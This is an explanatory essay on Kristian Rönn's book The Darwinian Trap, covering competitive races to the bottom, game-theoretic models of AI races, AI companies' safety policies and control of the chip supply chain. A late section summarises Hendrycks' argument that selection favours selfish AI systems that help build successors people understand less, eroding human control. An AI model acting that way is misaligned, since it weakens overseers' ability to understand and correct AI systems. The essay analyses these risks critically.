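# Kristian Rönn's The Darwinian Trap: competitive pressure, races to the bottom and AI

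## Who is Kristian Rönn, and what does he mean by a Darwinian trap?

*The Darwinian Trap* (2024), by the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, is about why people, companies and states so often do things that harm everyone, themselves included. Rönn attributes this to selection pressure, meaning that some feature of their surroundings makes certain behaviours survive and spread more than others. The behaviours that spread are often harmful. For example, a company that pays to clean up its waste is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. On this view, replacing the people in charge changes little because their successors face the same pressure. Rönn applies the idea to pollution, scientific fraud, nuclear weapons and the race to build artificial intelligence, which he considers the most pressing case.

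Rönn studied mathematics, philosophy and computer science. His first job after graduating, in 2013 and 2014, was at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched risks to human survival. Its director, Nick Bostrom, was then writing *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines cleverer than people. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Rönn said he left the field because newspapers illustrated every story about AI risk with Terminators and lobbying for global rules seemed impossible. He turned to climate policy because it had momentum and he wanted to learn how countries come to govern anything together, though he never thought climate was the most important problem. In 2014 he co-founded Normative, a Stockholm company whose software calculates businesses' carbon emissions. He was part of Sweden's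 delegation to the UN climate conferences for several years.

The publisher's biography calls him Normative's chief executive, which was true when the book came out on 24 September 2024. He had held the post since the company's founding, according to ESG Today's *Carbon Accounting Software Provider Normative Appoints Sebastien Blanc as New CEO*. On 3 December, Normative (2024) announced that Sebastien Blanc was taking over and that Rönn would stay on as founder and board member. ChatGPT had meanwhile drawn him back to AI. He has contributed to AI policy in the EU and at the UN, written a report on the business of checking AI systems, and co-founded Lucid Computing, which develops ways to track where AI chips are.

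### Selection without genes

Rönn's theory starts from natural selection. Mice vary in colour, birds of prey catch the conspicuous ones more often, and the survivors pass their colour on. Rönn calls these three steps variation, selection and retention. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the first of three posts summarising the book on LessWrong (a forum on rationality and AI risk), he argues that the same steps work on anything that meets the three conditions, whether chemicals, companies, countries or ideas. Social media platforms, for instance, vary in how they present content. When one introduces infinite scroll, or a feed that favours outrage, its users stay longer. Rivals copy the feature or lose their audience, and after a while the whole industry has it.

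On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Rönn what passes on traits in a company, as genes pass on a mouse's colour. Rönn answered that culture does, through what the biologist Richard Dawkins named memes, units of behaviour that people copy from one another. Inside companies, memes spread mostly through strategy documents. For example, one platform earns money by charging advertisers per click, and others adopt the model because it is profitable. Among states, memes spread through laws, such as those that treat a corporation as a legal person.

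Rönn uses the term *Darwinian demon* for a selection pressure that rewards short-sighted behaviour with harmful wider consequences, and *Darwinian angel* for one that rewards mutually beneficial cooperation. "Demon" always refers to the pressure, not to a person. His examples range from cancer to grade inflation. Tax havens are a clear example. A small state cuts its taxes to attract capital, other states cut theirs in response, and governments everywhere have less to spend on infrastructure and basic research.

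The book's moral argument follows from that definition. In *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, a December 2024 episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Rönn retold the book's opening story, about the mining town of Picher, Oklahoma. Lead mining made Picher rich and fast-growing in the early twentieth century. It also left heaps of toxic waste next to the town, where children played, and people sickened and died until Picher became a ghost town. Rönn does not think the mine's executives were evil. He argues that a chief executive who passes up profit has to answer to a board, the board to investors, and those investors to investors of their own. He says he knows this pressure from having done the job. He therefore objects to blaming a few "bad apples" and would rather look at the incentives around them.

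Competitive pressure explains why a kind of conduct is common across an industry, but it doesn't show that each manager had no choice, and firms in the same market do behave differently. Rönn is careful about this in his post, where he frees individuals only from *sole* responsibility. He is less careful at the end of the Greenberg interview, where he says that people should hate the game and not the players.

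### Targets and what they leave out

Rönn uses a company that makes a new kind of sponge to illustrate why success by one standard can do damage by others. The company measures itself by profit, reasoning that more profit means more sponges and cleaner dishes, but this measure leaves out workers' welfare and the environment. Rönn makes the strong claim that, where resources are limited, optimising for one thing while being indifferent to another means optimising *against* the other.

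The claim that indifference does harm holds where spending on the neglected goal takes money from profitable uses and earns nothing back, a condition Rönn leaves unstated. Say the company has 100 to divide between making sponges and treating its waste water. If profit depends only on the sponges, it earns most by spending all 100 on them. But if customers pay more for a sponge from a clean factory, some spending on the water raises profit, and even a company that cares only about profit will do it. The condition applies to a great deal of pollution but much less to product quality, which buyers can see. Rönn also grants that self-interest in free markets has lifted billions of people out of poverty.

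Even a measure that starts out good stops being good once people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Rönn said on The Jim Rutt Show that this happens because improving the number is usually easier than doing the work it stands for. The American bank Wells Fargo set its staff aggressive targets for new customer accounts, tied bonuses to them, and might dismiss those who fell short. Employees began opening accounts that customers had never agreed to, so the number of new accounts no longer measured how many satisfied customers the bank had gained. Rutt, the host, recalled finding that his mother, who had dementia, had four Wells Fargo accounts for no good reason.

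Rönn finds the same thing in science, where researchers who need grants can raise their citation counts by slicing data until something looks statistically significant. He also finds it in companies' environmental and social ratings, where writing policies costs far less than cutting emissions. The ratings example comes from his own field, and it matters for his remedy because the reputational markets he proposes would also score organisations.

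### The overfishing game

Goodhart's law explains how people come to chase the wrong thing. It doesn't explain why they carry on when all of them can see where it leads. For that Rönn turns to game theory and to the cod of the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, which fishing fleets depleted until the stock collapsed. His post describes the outcomes in words. With made-up numbers, each boat's profit over ten years in millions, the game looks like this:

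| | Boat B keeps to its quota | Boat B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat A keeps to its quota** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **Boat A overfishes** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps to its quota, A earns 6 by doing the same and 8 by overfishing. If B overfishes, A earns 1 by keeping to its quota and 2 by overfishing. A earns more by overfishing in either case, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both overfish and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 6 each. Game theorists call this result a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing course alone. They also call it inefficient because another outcome would leave both better off.

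The captains overfish because of the payoffs, not because they are stupid or short-sighted. Even if they know exactly what is happening to the cod, they have the same reason to overfish until the payoffs change. If each overfishing boat is fined 3, the reward for overfishing drops from 8 to 5 when the other boat holds back, and from 2 to minus 1 when it doesn't. Keeping to the quota is then the better choice whatever the other boat does. Any fine above 2 would work, provided that somebody collects it. Rönn credits EU rules with giving the depleted Baltic Sea a chance in this way.

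With the same payoffs, overfishing also spreads by selection. Suppose a share *p* of boats in a large fleet keep to their quotas, and boats meet in random pairs. A boat that holds back earns an average of 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*. One that overfishes earns 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 6*p*. The overfisher always earns more, by 1 + *p*. If profitable owners buy more boats, or if others copy them, *p* falls towards zero without any captain having to calculate anything, and average profit falls with it from 6 to 2. This is Rönn's claim that defectors gradually displace cooperators unless something enforces cooperation. The argument depends heavily on the random pairing. One reader of the post cited a paper to argue that intelligent agents who cooperate among themselves can outcompete defectors. Rönn agreed that it was a good point and left his answer for the second post.

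### Moloch and other ancestors

Very little of this is new, and Rönn doesn't claim it is. The best-known forerunner is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, an ancient god who demanded child sacrifice, stands for whatever sustains a system that everyone hates. His subject was the multipolar trap, in which competitors each do what harms them all because anyone who abstains alone loses. When a contest rewards one thing, a competitor can get ahead by sacrificing another, but soon everyone has made the same sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to put human values ahead of the competition.

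Alexander had *Superintelligence* on his desk that month, and Bostrom had been writing about where unguided evolution might take humanity since 2004, so the essay and Rönn's time in Oxford draw on some of the same ideas. Another influence is Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on civilisational risk. He argued on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 7*) that the many possible catastrophes all come from a few underlying "generator functions". *Existential Risk*, on his website Civilization Emerging, traces these to the habit of treating choices as moves in a game to be won. Rönn's post uses the same term in a section headed "Natural Selection: the Generator Function of Existential Risks". Liv Boeree, a podcaster, has brought Moloch to a wider public with a TED talk and the example of beauty filters. Once some influencers use AI to perfect their faces, the rest must follow or lose viewers.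 Rönn thanks Schmachtenberger and Boeree in his acknowledgements.

Rönn told Rutt that he coined "Darwinian trap" because he wanted a more descriptive name that stressed natural selection. He added that since Boeree's talk, he would probably lean towards "Moloch" if he were writing the book again, because he sees no use in having several names for one concept.

The older debate also produced an objection that applies to Rönn. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on an economics and science blog, finds Alexander too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when 95% would be enough to change the outcome. The fishing game allows a rough test. Suppose each captain values the other's profit at a fraction *w* of their own. If B holds back, restraint is worth 6 + 6*w* to A and overfishing is worth 8 + *w*, so A does better by holding back only when *w* is above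 0.4. A *w* of 0.05 is far too low. But if the payoff from cheating falls from 8 to 6.2, the threshold drops to 0.04, and two captains who are 95% selfish can both hold back. Whether a little unselfishness is enough therefore depends on how much a cheat stands to gain, which neither Alexander's argument nor Rönn's can settle in general.

### One demon or several?

Rönn treats multipolar traps, coordination problems, races to the bottom and the tragedy of the commons as alternative terms for his demons, but they aren't quite the same thing, and his own examples differ more than the list suggests. In the fishing game, the people who do the damage also suffer it, and all of them would sign an enforceable agreement to stop. At Wells Fargo, employees competed under a target that their own management had set and could have withdrawn, so ending the competition didn't require an agreement among employees.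 Tumour cells multiply at the body's expense and die with it, but they can't make choices or agreements. Alexander's earlier essay also mixed different kinds of problem. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* sorts that essay's examples into prisoner's dilemmas, including overfishing, and races to the bottom.

The definition shifts too. In the first post, a demon drives *short-sighted* behaviour, but in the second, Rönn restates it as a pressure to harm others for personal gain. Greenberg pointed out that these can differ. A predator that gets better at hunting harms its prey, but the predators may thrive for millions of years as long as they don't eat the last of the prey. Rönn conceded the point at once. The difference matters in practice because people caught in a short-sighted race have a reason to accept rules that would save them, whereas someone who profits indefinitely from harming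 others has none. "Darwinian demon" works well enough as a prompt to look for the incentive behind a harm, but anyone who wants a remedy has to go back to the separate older concepts.

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. They use it to dispute a claim about AI systems, but it also applies to companies. A mouse gets its genes from two parents and can't revise them, whereas a company can copy any competitor, drop a strategy that has stopped working, and sometimes plan a change years ahead. Companies are therefore less Darwinian than mice. This weakens one step in Rönn's reasoning, because managers can sometimes foresee the results of a strategy, while natural selection can't foresee the results of a mutation. The trap survives this objection because,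 as the example of the captains showed, people who must act alone can't escape it even when they see it coming. But then game theory explains most of the trap, and the evolutionary part adds a narrower claim about which firms will still be around after a few decades of competition.

Readers on LessWrong raised several of these doubts. One called it a common misconception that evolution is an optimisation algorithm, and pointed to the philosopher Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Another answered that Okasha repeatedly accepts natural selection as an optimising *process*, while discussing how far it falls short of the best solutions, and never uses the word "algorithm". Rönn said he used "algorithm" and "process" more or less as synonyms and was happy to switch. A third commenter held that "natural selection" and "fitness" are only shorthand for patterns of physical objects.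 Rönn replied that describing his subject in terms of chemistry would be like describing a computer program by its logic gates. The choice of wording makes little difference to his argument, which depends on selection favouring what works now, without regard to later costs.

Rönn didn't reply to a harder question in the same thread. The commenter observed that natural selection also explains why bodies resist cancer and why most viruses don't kill their hosts, and asked whether Rönn was using "evolution" only by analogy, since nobody derives the business cycle from gene frequencies. Rönn's later answer to Greenberg partly addresses this by naming memes and strategy documents as what companies copy. But the answer doesn't measure how faithfully companies copy them, or how much of an industry's conduct comes from scrupulous firms going out of business and how much from ordinary managers responding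 to ordinary incentives.

### How readers took the book

Independent criticism is scarce and comes mostly from ordinary readers. By December 2025, *The Darwinian Trap* had 75 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 3.7 out of 5, and 17 written reviews, a small and self-selected sample. Several reviewers accept the book's account of the problem but doubt its solutions. Hampus Jakobsson loved much of the book but did not believe in its solutions, while admitting to having no better ones. Mary Argetsvell thought some of the proposals were excellent in theory but unachievable in practice, and Martin Polakovič, writing in Slovak, called the second half idealistic to the point of being infantile. One reader dismissed the whole book as marketing for Rönn's certification software.

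Andrea Wenger challenged the premise instead. She wrote that Indigenous groups often plan for the long term, so short-term thinking may come more from capitalism and colonialism than from human evolution. This weakens the claim in the publisher's summary that humans are "intrinsically wired" for short-term success, as well as the passages where Rönn writes about innate tendencies. It weakens the fishing game less, because the game doesn't depend on a theory of human nature. A community that has fished sustainably for centuries may have rules that change the payoffs.

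The most common reaction on LessWrong was that the book's ideas were familiar. Sebastian Schmidt congratulated Rönn but said many of the concepts were already well known there. He asked whether the book's contribution was to focus on multipolar traps, present them as the root of the largest risks, and propose a way out through the supply chains that companies depend on. He suggested that the supply-chain proposal might be the most novel part. Rönn told him he was correct.

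## Why does he think competition could end in catastrophe, and does the AI race fit?

Selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. A cell that multiplied without restraint would do well for a while, but animals exist because their bodies evolved ways to suppress such cells. Rönn counts the selection pressure behind this suppression among his "Darwinian angels". His *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* lists eight contests between cheats and cooperators, starting with simple molecules. The last is between today's nations and cultures, and he puts a question mark in place of its cooperative solution.

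### Ten billion rooms

Rönn suspects that the angels won the earlier contests partly by luck. He borrows an image from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones carry manageable risks, and a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. Rönn thinks evolution draws from an urn too, and that its black balls would be "kamikaze" mutations, which help an organism at first and later wipe out all life. His Fragility of Life Hypothesis is the conjecture that life shaped by natural selection tends to produce the means of its own destruction.

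Rönn argues that life's four billion years of survival don't show that it is safe, using a thought experiment about 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. Suppose every room has a 1 in 6 chance of dying out in each generation. After *n* generations, about 10 billion × (5/6)^*n* rooms are left, which is 1.6 billion after 10 generations, 120 after 100 and one after 126. The inhabitants of the last room would see an unbroken record of survival and probably think life was safe, yet they still face a 1 in 6 chance of extinction in the next generation. This is survivorship bias, since only the survivors are there to study the record. But their record would look the same if the risk were zero, so the experiment removes a reason for confidence without giving any reason to think life is fragile.

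When Schmidt asked for the best argument against the hypothesis, Rönn said that once life is diverse, one mutation is unlikely to kill all of it, and whatever survives can multiply until populations settle again. The fossil record fits this objection fairly well. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, which was poisonous to many organisms of the time, but life recovered.

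Rönn also points to the absence of visible aliens. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg objected that an AI that killed its makers could still spread through the galaxy, so AI disasters wouldn't explain the absence. Rönn replied that life elsewhere probably destroyed itself long before it could build AI. If so, the absence of visible aliens isn't evidence about AI.

### The older arms races

The rest of Rönn's case doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Societies that extract resources quickly become powerful and displace those that don't, and Rönn says nearly half of all species are at risk of extinction within a lifetime as a result. Competition for those resources also rewards better weapons, from stone axes to nuclear bombs.

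A small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up. If the chance of war is *q* each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − (1 − *q*)^100. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt worked out that 2% a year gives 87%. Rönn cited his friend Seth Baum's estimate of about 1% a year, based on past incidents, which gives 63%. Both results assume a constant risk, although it surely rises in a crisis and could fall with disarmament. A study that Rönn cites projects 5 billion deaths from a large war between Russia and the United States. Even that would leave billions alive, so it falls short of the black ball in his theory.

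Engineered pandemics worry him more than nuclear weapons. He thinks they could kill far more people, and that states will be tempted to develop the pathogens for fear that a rival will do so first. Most states have signed a treaty against biological weapons, but no global police force can enforce it.

### What AI adds

Rönn ranks AI above these dangers because it could multiply them, and he calls it a "meta technology". Humans invented every weapon so far, and there are limits to what they can think of. An AI cleverer than people would remove those limits and, in Bostrom's terms, supply a new urn. Each new weapon could then start its own race.

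His example is a drug company whose AI, as he told Rutt, discovered 40,000 new chemical weapons. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a fourth author reported the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, but nobody made any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, adds that nobody tested them either and that some were already known chemical-warfare agents. The molecules were therefore predictions rather than new weapons. The result supports Rönn's claim that AI can speed up the search for weapons, but it is little evidence of how much easier AI makes it to build one.

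Rönn then argues that nobody feels able to stop. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but he says none of them signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause. He thinks a company that pauses loses investors and talented staff to those that carry on. In his account, each company also believes it is the responsible one, so it can justify to itself doing fewer safety tests if this helps it win. He thinks governments reason in much the same way, as the scientists at Los Alamos did when they feared a German bomb.

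Better engineering wouldn't be enough to fix this. *Technical alignment* is the problem of making AI systems act reliably in line with human values. Rönn calls solving it necessary, but says a chief executive would still choose an AI that maximises profit over one that maximises human welfare, and an army at war would choose the one that wins.

He supports this with a study of self-driving cars, published in *Science* in 2016. He writes that most participants wanted cars to protect everyone, including pedestrians, but were "three times less likely" to buy such a car themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of US residents. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated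 how likely they were to buy a car that would minimise deaths and one that would protect its passengers. On a scale up to 100, the median was 19 for the first car and 50 for the second.

Rönn's "three times" is therefore roughly right as a ratio of ratings, but these aren't shares of buyers, and nobody could buy either car in 2015. In another of the surveys, the median rating was 59 for a car free of government rules and 21 for one that the law required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Rönn wants rules that make well-behaved AI the practical choice, but this survey suggests that a rule can also put buyers off.

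By September 2025 he was most worried that companies and governments that hand over work and decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, gradually leaving people with little influence. He told Greenberg that even the harshest dictator needs people to work, but might not need them once AI can do the work. He thought this gradual loss of influence was more likely than a sudden loss of control, because making models smarter seemed to take exponentially more computing power.

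### Does racing always pay?

In the overfishing game, a captain does better by overfishing no matter what the other captain does. Rönn assumes that arms races eventually reach the same point, where "a nation-state cannot simply choose to opt out". But in an AI race, unlike in overfishing, a single disaster could destroy everything the winner hoped to gain.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Oxford institute where Rönn worked, models such a race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

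Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With μ = 1, two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) each choose *s* = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five such teams face an 80% chance. If the two teams are only half as hostile, both choose full safety without any agreement. Two bitter enemies also choose full safety if μ is 2, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

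Less obviously, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two enemies learn how capable they both are, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it takes more chances. This result is about knowing what a rival can do, not whether it is keeping a promise, since the model includes no promises. The model also assumes that bitter enemies consider a disaster no worse than losing, and that no team can decline to race.

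Later papers added the option of holding back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only for fear of being left behind. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds 1/9, so very little trust is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rank the four outcomes in the same order in *Against racing to AGI*.

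This result depends on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same, and if it were worth 11, no amount of trust would make holding back worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman defend the low number by accepting the premise of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. If it did, rivals might attack to prevent that dominance, losing control of the superintelligence would be fatal, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy.

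Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out where one game turns into the other. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the catastrophe costs both states *C*. For two equally capable states, in a fairly predictable race where the loser gets nothing, their formulas give these results:

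| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, otherwise races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses, whatever the other does |

Rönn's account fits the top row. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits makes a pause easier. Unequal states can also end up with the leader pausing and the laggard racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

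Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Even so, Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a pause. Most people would put human extinction far above 8.9 on this scale, and a government that did so and believed the risk was 15% would stop unilaterally. Governments carry on, which suggests that they think the risk is much smaller, value winning more highly, or don't decide as a single rational actor would. If leaders put the risk at 5%, the first threshold rises to about 2.9, and a developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to race.

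So Rönn goes too far in calling these races "inevitable". The distinction also affects the remedy. If racing is always the best choice for each side, someone has to change the incentives, as the fine did for the fishing boats. In a trust dilemma, it may be enough if each side can check that the other is holding back.

### What the companies have promised

AI companies' safety policies are some of the best available evidence on how they respond to rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. The new version allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more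 protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks, and published a companion document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU.

Anthropic went further when it issued a new version of its safety policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier version required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety controls, as Firstpost reported. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version drops that promise and turns some security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It doesn't lower any safeguard already in place, and it adds regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals.

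Anthropic's explanation closely resembles Rönn's argument. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, the company warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments it found reasonable, though he preferred an open retreat to a silent one.

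These changes show that competition weakens promises, or at least that companies find it a respectable reason for weakening them. A company that simply wanted to release its models sooner would give the same explanation. GovAI notes that Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards where they work better and cost about the same. This detail favours the trust dilemma, since conditional promises can raise standards as well as lower them. Anthropic kept the appendix on commitments related to competitors in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

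Companies have also held back voluntarily. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would misuse the full one. It published the full model that November. After training the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, Anthropic used it for safety research and delayed its release because it didn't want to speed up the race.

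Both cases show that competitors can sometimes restrain themselves, but both companies only delayed a release. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. A company would give up far more by pausing training, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

### Selection among the AIs themselves

Rönn writes mainly about selection among companies and states, while the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the idea to AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that these systems meet the conditions for natural selection and that it will tend to favour selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which summarises the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build cleverer successors that those people understand less well. This counts as selfish, whatever the AI's motives,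 because people lose some of their control. As people automate more work, they could end up among competing AIs that they can no longer control.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that this looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to keep, and they can look ahead and select for obedience, as breeders did with dogs. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish machines if customers want docile ones. They do agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

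This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but most of Rönn's argument still holds. Domestication mainly protects the owner, and an obedient guard dog can still bite strangers. If a company wants profit no matter who gets hurt, or an army wants victory, an obedient AI will help them get it, and the harm will fall on people who had no say in the choice. Domestication is less reassuring about the gradual handover that Rönn described to Greenberg, because once AI advisers make the real decisions in companies and ministries, they may also choose the next generation of AI.

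## Could a few critical suppliers restrain AI developers?

If companies and states race because restraint costs them, then restraint has to start paying. Rönn calls this change the Great Bootstrap: people would redesign the environment they compete in so that cooperation wins everywhere. To work out how, he turns to *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. Nowak asked when helping can spread by selection if it costs the helper *c* and gives someone else a benefit *b*. He found five mechanisms, each of which works only if the benefit is large enough compared with the cost:

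| Mechanism | Why helping pays | Helping can spread if |
|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | The recipient shares the helper's genes | *b*/*c* > 1/*r*, where *r* is how closely they are related |
| **Direct reciprocity** | The recipient may return the favour | *b*/*c* > 1/*w*, where *w* is the chance of another encounter |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | Others hear of it and help the helper | *b*/*c* > 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation |
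| **Network reciprocity** | Helpers cluster together | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the number of neighbours each has |
| **Multi-level selection** | Groups of helpers outcompete other groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the group size and *m* the number of groups |

Rönn thinks three of these can't work globally, because kin selection works only within families, direct reciprocity only between pairs who deal with each other, and network reciprocity only in small groups. That leaves multi-level selection, which he takes to mean a dominant authority that punishes defectors, and indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have helped others and shun the rest.

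Rönn dismisses direct reciprocity too quickly. Only a few companies and two states lead in AI, and they deal with each other all the time. If the benefit of cooperation is three times what a party gives up for it, Nowak's formula requires only that the chance of another round, *w*, be greater than one in three. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties without a world government above them. A stronger reason to doubt reciprocity is that a race to superintelligence might have no next round. If the winner could dominate the loser for good, *w* would be close to zero. Rönn's use of multi-level selection is also loose, since a world government would have no rival groups to outcompete.

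### World government and its dangers

An authority above all the competitors could collect the fine that ends the overfishing game. Rönn accepts this, and says rulers have long consolidated power because one empire is easier to keep in order than many rival fiefdoms. But states rarely give up power willingly, so most empires grew by conquest. The victors of the Second World War set up the United Nations to prevent another such war, but Rönn thinks it now does little more than advise because it can't police its strongest members. He adds that global reform usually follows a catastrophe, which would be too late if the catastrophe were human extinction.

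The European Union is a partial exception. Its members agreed, without being conquered, to let common institutions make some of their laws, and in return their companies can sell across the whole market. The arrangement took decades to build, though, and a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020. States will evidently trade some independence for access to something they want, and Rönn's alternative relies on a similar bargain.

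His other objection is that a world government might succeed too well. Bostrom's paper on the urn of inventions describes a "High-Tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. If the system detects suspicious behaviour, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who decides what to do. Bostrom meant to provoke debate about how much freedom people should trade for safety. Rönn fears that a global government founded only to prevent catastrophes would end up building such a system, so he prefers to spread the power to say no among many parties.

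He still supports some central rules. He says he has used his time and contacts to support the EU AI Act, the UN's Global Digital Compact and SB 1047, a bill on precautions for the largest AI models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### Who can say no

Rönn argues that nobody makes anything complicated alone. His example is a YouTuber who spent six months and $1,500 making a chicken sandwich from scratch, growing the ingredients himself. A dangerous technology needs many suppliers, investors and skilled workers. A *governance node* is Rönn's term for any of them whose refusal would halt the project. His examples are suppliers of computer chips in the case of AI, uranium in the case of nuclear weapons, laboratory equipment in the case of bioweapons and fossil fuels in the case of climate change.

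A supplier's power depends on whether the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose a developer needs three components, and each supplier independently has a 30% chance of refusing to sell. If each component has only one supplier, the chance that a refusal stops the project is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. If each component has three suppliers, the project stops only if all three suppliers of the same component refuse, and the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.3^3)^3, or about 8%.

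Supplier control would work better for chips than for most of Rönn's other examples. Many countries sell fossil fuels, and thousands of ordinary laboratories need equipment that could also make a pathogen, but the chip supply chain is much narrower. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia, in California, designs AI chips that TSMC makes, and developers buy them or rent them from cloud companies. Google designs its own AI chips, so a developer can do without Nvidia, but Google also depends on TSMC.

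In Rönn's example, TSMC stops supplying a company called Irresponsible AI Inc. because it fears that ASML would otherwise stop supplying TSMC. Rönn also proposes reputation scores, which are meant to give both suppliers a reason to forgo the revenue. Even a complete refusal to supply chips would take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres keep working for years.

So far, governments have imposed most of the restrictions on supply. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported a further interim rule in mid-November. These controls confirm that the supply chain has points where pressure can be applied. But they select buyers by country, so they don't limit a reckless developer in California. Rönn wants suppliers to select buyers by their conduct.

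Rönn hopes that the pressure will eventually lead to cooperation. The United States and its allies dominate chip design and manufacturing, while China and its allies control most of the minerals that chipmakers need. He expects the two sides to use this leverage against each other at first, in a worsening trade war. He thinks they may later realize that neither can dominate the other and start to negotiate, perhaps setting up a multinational consortium to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people in every area.

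US-China relations in 2026 fit the trade war better than the consortium. When Congress moved to put three measures against China's access to chip technology into its annual defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to a July report (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That doesn't refute Rönn, who predicted a bad phase and set no date for its end. But his reasoning has a gap, because mutual dependence encourages negotiation only while it lasts, and every new restriction gives the other side a reason to find its own minerals or build its own chip factories.

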